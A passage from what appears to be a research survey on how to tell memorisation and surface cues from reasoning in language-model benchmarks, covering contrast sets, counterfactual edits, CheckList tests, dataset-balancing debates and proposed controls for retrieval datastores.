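The imitation training made stored text easier to recover. Given the start of an answer from the biology training data, the memory reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary model. When the task was to complete a particular four-word phrase, the rates were 56.5% and 22.6%. Unlike the scores on the nine datasets, these results are direct evidence that the memory memorises training text.

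Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied the effect of adding retrieved documents to the prompt, again without using the suite. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, so they could build one datastore from text a model had trained on and another from text it had not. For the larger models, retrieving text from the training data gave 72–92% of the improvement that retrieving unseen text did. Retrieval can therefore help a model use information it has already seen in training.

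Retrieval improved the probability of the correct answer more for small models with little training, but it improved multiple-choice accuracy more for larger models with more training. When Singh and colleagues wrote search queries that took the correct answer into account, results improved on knowledge-heavy tasks and changed little on the others. They suggest that performance on reasoning-heavy tasks is limited by "computation over knowledge", which better retrieval does not supply.

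## Which controls can separate pattern matching from reasoning?

A model can label "Not a bad film" correctly from memory, by counting words or by reading carefully, and its benchmark score will be the same. To tell these apart, researchers need a control, which is a comparison that changes one thing and for which the rival explanations predict different results.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe the underlying problem as one of construct validity, which is how well a test score supports a claim about the ability being tested. The idea comes from psychology, where tests try to measure traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to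 compare results. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

They recommend separately measuring any other ability that could affect the score. For the nine-dataset suite, this would mean reporting a word-count classifier's score next to the language model's. Calling the suite "memory-intensive" is also a claim about what it measures, and that claim needs evidence that scores rise because of what a model has stored.

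### Edits that change the label

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make small edits to test items from ten datasets, usually changing the correct label. An item's edited versions form its contrast set. The experts tried to leave any surface cues in place, so a model that relied on those cues would keep its old answer. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to make similar edits to IMDb film reviews and SNLI pairs.

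*SALAD* (2025) gives an example of an edited review. The original begins "Long, boring, blasphemous", and in the second sentence the reviewer has never been "so glad to see ending credits roll". The edited version begins "Long, fascinating, soulful" and changes "glad" to "sad", which makes the review positive. A model that recalled the original would still answer "negative". Counting favourable and unfavourable words would probably classify both versions correctly, because the opening adjectives change too. The second sentence alone would be a harder test, since "glad" expresses a complaint there and "sad" expresses praise.

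In one of the entailment edits, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" becomes "An elderly person in a crowd pushing a wheelchair". The hypothesis is still "There is an elderly woman in a crowd", but the label changes from entailment to neutral. A hypothesis-only classifier gives the same answer both times, so it must get at least one wrong. A model that looks for shared words could get both right, because "woman" appears only in the original premise.

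If a classifier ignores the edits and its accuracy on the original items is a, its accuracy on the edited items is 1 − a when there are two labels, because every right answer becomes wrong and every wrong answer becomes right. With three labels, and one edit for each of the two new labels, it is (1 − a)/2. The table compares these predicted accuracies with the results of Kaushik and colleagues.

| Classifier | What workers edited | Original items | Edited items | Predicted if it ignored the edits |
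|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Review | 80.0% | 51.0% | 20.0% |
| BERT | Review | 93.2% | 88.3% | 6.8% |
| Hypothesis only | Premise | 69.0% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| BERT | Premise | 90.4% | 54.3% | 4.8% |
| BERT | Hypothesis | 90.4% | 74.3% | 4.8% |

The hypothesis-only classifier, which cannot see the edited premises, scored almost exactly as predicted. BERT lost 36 points on the same pairs but still scored far more than 4.8%, so it must have used many of the premises.

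On the IMDb contrast sets, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of cases. These figures imply that it almost never got both wrong, so in about 22% of cases it must have given both versions the same label, even though the correct labels differed. Some of the researchers scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited reviews were not harder for people.

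A high score on edited reviews is weak evidence of reasoning. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the word-count classifier on both original and edited reviews, it scored 83.7% on the originals and 87.3% on the edited ones. Most of the edits evidently changed the balance of favourable and unfavourable words. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) warns that editors who follow simple patterns may change only a few of the features that matter.

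A low score on edited text can also mislead, because the text may be unfamiliar in style. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model may also keep its old answer either because it has memorised the item or because it relies on a cue in the unedited words. Newly written items, like the 2026 sentence pairs in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, are better for separating these two explanations.

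### Edits written by models

Language models can now write the edits, which makes large tests easier to build. *iFlip* (2026) lists AG News alongside IMDb and SNLI as a common choice for such work, so the method extends to topic classification. But automatically edited texts don't always have the intended label. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used a language model to check whether the negation in 126,756 negated questions applied to the whole question and changed nothing else, and 16.9% failed. Of the failures, 84% used "never", which the judging model took to add a claim about time.

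The rules for accepting an edit can also change the task. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), two judging models must approve each new premise, and they must treat anything the premise leaves out as nonexistent. Under this rule, the premise "A man is walking" contradicts the hypothesis "A dog is nearby". The pair is neutral under the usual definition, so a model that applied that definition would be marked wrong.

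In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) avoided some of these problems by editing logical formulas instead of sentences. For example, they replaced an "or" with an "and", or removed a "not". A program that solves logic problems then worked out the new answer, and a language model reworded the sentence to match the edited formula. Some edits changed the answer and others did not, which provides a control for the effect of editing itself.

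The experiments covered seven open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, all much weaker than the best models of 2026. The table gives the results for four of them on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday language. All the models wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Change in accuracy, same answer | Change in accuracy, new answer | Gave the old answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
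| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 27.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 15.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | 23.2% |

Unfamiliar wording cannot easily explain this pattern, since edits that preserved the answer did little harm. Memory of the original problems could explain it, but so could ordinary mistakes. FOLIO has three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a model that picked randomly between the two wrong answers would give the old one in half of its errors. Thatikonda and colleagues accept that Qwen's errors may come from difficulty with the reasoning. An edit may also turn a plausible premise into a false one, and a model relying on general knowledge could then give the old answer.

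*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) edits problems by adding a supporting fact, adding a fact that defeats the conclusion, removing a needed fact or adding an irrelevant one. It then measures two errors, keeping an answer that should change and changing one that should stay the same. Qwen3-1.7B got 20 of 30 problems right before the edits and 14 after. Among the problems it had first answered correctly, it kept 60% of the answers that should have changed and never changed one that should have stayed the same.

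The second measure alone would make Qwen3-1.7B look reliable. The even smaller Qwen3-0.6B also made no needless changes, but only because it answered "uncertain" to every edited problem. Dhanda asked both versions of each question in one conversation, so a model may have kept its earlier answer to stay consistent. Asking each version in a separate conversation would rule out that explanation.

### Simple tests of one ability

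*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that starts from a list of abilities, such as understanding negation, and uses templates to produce many simple tests of each. Some tests are short sentences with an obvious label. Others make a change to an existing text that should leave the model's answer the same, such as replacing one city with another. A third kind makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline.

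They tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2, where the two had scored 92.7% and 94.8%.

| Test | Example | BERT failed | RoBERTa failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negation far from the opinion | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| Change of opinion | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 18.8% | 11.0% |
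| Change of place name | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Negation without an opinion | "This aircraft is not private" | 98.4% | 95.4% |

The two models were about two points apart on SST-2, but their failure rates on the first kind of negation differed by 78 points. We would expect this result if BERT had relied on the word "awful" and ignored the negation.

The last row is much less informative. The correct answer is "neutral", a label that SST-2 does not have. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds. Training a model only to choose between positive and negative does little to encourage such probabilities, so the model's failures here may have nothing to do with negation.

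More recent models did much better on similar tests. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the altered sentiment inputs in *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 74% to 90%, depending on the kind of alteration. Gemini did worst on changes over time, with 13 errors in 50 tests. Both models misclassified 6% to 14% of the unaltered inputs, so the alterations may account for only some of the failures.

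Passing a CheckList test does not require much reasoning either. A model could pass the first negation test by learning that "but it wasn't" reverses whatever comes before it. Gardner and colleagues note the same limitation of contrast sets, which can show that a model is wrong near a particular item but can't confirm that it would be right on every similar one.

### Should any single word predict a label?

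Researchers disagree about which cues a good dataset should exclude. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | w) = 0.5 for every label y and word w. "Amazing" is more common in favourable reviews, but a competent reader knows it can appear in an unfavourable one. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues accept that a system built to sort reviews should use the word. Their rule is for tests of whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

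They also model how a cue can enter a dataset. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common under both labels, but the person collecting the texts rejects a share r of the negative ones that contain it. The share of texts with "amazing" that are positive is then

p(positive | amazing) = 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, this share is 67%, however much data the person collects. More data only makes the bias easier to detect. If a word appears in n texts and a share p̂ of them are positive, the test statistic is

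z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

A share of 55% could easily be chance in 100 texts (z = 1), but not in 10,000 (z = 10).

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues gave models single words from RTE and SNLI as input. On SNLI, the model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher when the word was strongly associated with that label than when it was weakly associated. For entailment on RTE, the difference was only 2.2 points, which they attribute to RTE's much smaller training set. One-word inputs are unnatural, but the result fits the other evidence that single-word cues matter less on RTE.

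Their theory also explains why a classifier that only counts words still does well on edited reviews. To remove word cues, edits should change the label about half the time, whichever words they alter. The edits to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, came close to this and removed nearly all the detectable word cues. The edits to IMDb always changed the label and left the word cues as strong as before.

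In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply that removing these correlations may be neither possible nor desirable. They give a toy training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

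To prevent this, we could also balance pairs of words, by adding a negative example of "very good", for instance. But then every phrase would appear with both labels and nothing would be left to learn. The same happens in any dataset if we balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the misleading correlations and keep the useful ones.

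They also argue that readers need default assumptions because texts leave so much unsaid. For example, readers assume that people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model that had unlearned this would understand less. But defaults can make a model overconfident. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2 gave "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" a positive label with 99.99% confidence. The surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant, so they suggest letting models decline to answer.

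Much of the disagreement comes from using "spurious" for different problems. The word "nobody" predicts contradiction in SNLI because of how workers wrote the hypotheses, whereas "amazing" predicts praise because of what it means. A training set can keep cues like "amazing". A test only has to include cases where the competing explanations predict different labels, as HANS does for word overlap. It doesn't have to balance every combination of words.

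### Looking at the steps

These tests don't directly show how a model reached its answer, so Nwadike and colleagues recommend judging whether its written steps are valid and reflect its actual process. Thatikonda and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen3-4B on law-school logic puzzles. In a sample of puzzles, the share of final answers supported by the written reasoning fell from 87.5% to 62.5% as they made up to three edits that preserved the answer, although accuracy on the full set barely changed. This is only a first indication, because the sample was small (the percentages fit 24 puzzles) and another language model did the judging.

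Researchers can also look inside the network, but they still need well-chosen test items. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A part of the network that responds to these people could represent either profession or gender. Researchers can tell which only by testing the model on items that have one without the other, such as a female doctor or a male nurse.

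### Controls for a datastore

For retrieval, researchers can change the datastore without changing the test items. The controls marked as proposals in the table follow from problems in the published comparisons on the nine datasets.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, label words and scoring rule, with and without the datastore | The scoring rule produces the gain | Shi and colleagues and Geng and colleagues ran it |
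| Same number of settings tried for every method, on items outside the test | One method had more tuning | Proposal |
| Unrelated datastore | Any text would help | Geng and colleagues ran it with mathematics textbooks |
| Shuffled next tokens | The neighbours only shift the balance between label words | Proposal |
| Near-duplicates of test items removed | The model copies from stored versions of the items | Geng and colleagues ran it for perplexity; for label accuracy, a proposal |
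| Paired test on individual items | The difference is chance | Proposal |

Unequal tuning may have favoured Memory Decoder and MLP Memory over the kNN-LM. A fairer comparison would try the same list of weights for each system on the training examples, then use the test items once.

An unrelated datastore should remove any gain that depends on the subject of the stored text. But even mathematics textbooks express some sentiment, so shuffling the next tokens would be a cleaner control. Shuffling would keep every stored context but pair it with a random next token from elsewhere in the datastore. The search would find the same neighbours, but their next tokens would be unrelated to the review.

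A shuffled datastore could still change answers. Suppose that "good" makes up 0.10% of its tokens and "bad" makes up 0.03%. With many neighbours, P_kNN will on average be close to these shares for every review. If the plain model gives "good" a probability of 0.00100 and "bad" 0.00110, and λ is 0.2, the mixed probabilities are

- good: 0.2 × 0.00100 + 0.8 × 0.00100 = 0.00100
- bad: 0.2 × 0.00030 + 0.8 × 0.00110 = 0.00094

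The label changes from negative to positive regardless of the review's text. If a real datastore and a shuffled one raised accuracy equally, the gain would come from this kind of shift, not from the neighbours' content.

A more limited shuffle could test for adaptation to a domain. It would swap next tokens only between film reviews, and only where the contexts end in the same words, such as "It was". The neighbours would still supply adjectives that film reviewers use, but from random reviews. A gain that remained after this shuffle but not after the full one would suggest the model benefited from the vocabulary of film reviews. Each shuffle is random, so researchers should repeat it several times and report the range of results.

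To test for copying, researchers could delete every stored passage that shares a long sequence of tokens with a test item. Because this would also remove some of the most relevant text, they should compare the result with that of deleting the same amount of randomly chosen text from the same source.

All of these comparisons need item-level results, because a stable score can hide many changed answers. On FOLIO, Gemma 3 27B went from 81.2% to 82.1% after one edit that preserved the correct answer. The percentages are consistent with 117 problems, 68 of which had such an edit. Eleven answers switched between right and wrong, so six must have become right and five must have become wrong. If a retrieval study published these two counts for each dataset, readers could run McNemar's test themselves.

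### What different results would support

The outcomes below assume that the differences are larger than chance would produce.

| Outcome | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls when edits change the label but not when they preserve it, and the model mostly keeps its old answers | Reliance on unedited cues or memory of the original items |
| Accuracy falls equally for both kinds of edit | Unfamiliar or unclear wording |
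| Accuracy holds for both kinds of edit, and a word-count classifier does as well | No conclusion about reasoning, since word counts are enough |
| Accuracy holds for both kinds of edit on new items, while word-count and hypothesis-only classifiers fail | Combining information from different parts of the text, though perhaps by a fixed routine |
| Retrieval helps equally with real and fully shuffled next tokens | A shift in the balance between label words |
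| The gain survives shuffling within film reviews but not across the datastore | Adaptation to the vocabulary of the domain |
| The gain disappears without near-duplicates but survives random deletion | Copying from stored versions of the test items |
| The gain needs correctly paired next tokens but not near-duplicates | Use of similar passages as examples |
| Further training on the same text gives an equal gain | Useful text, but no special benefit from a separate datastore |
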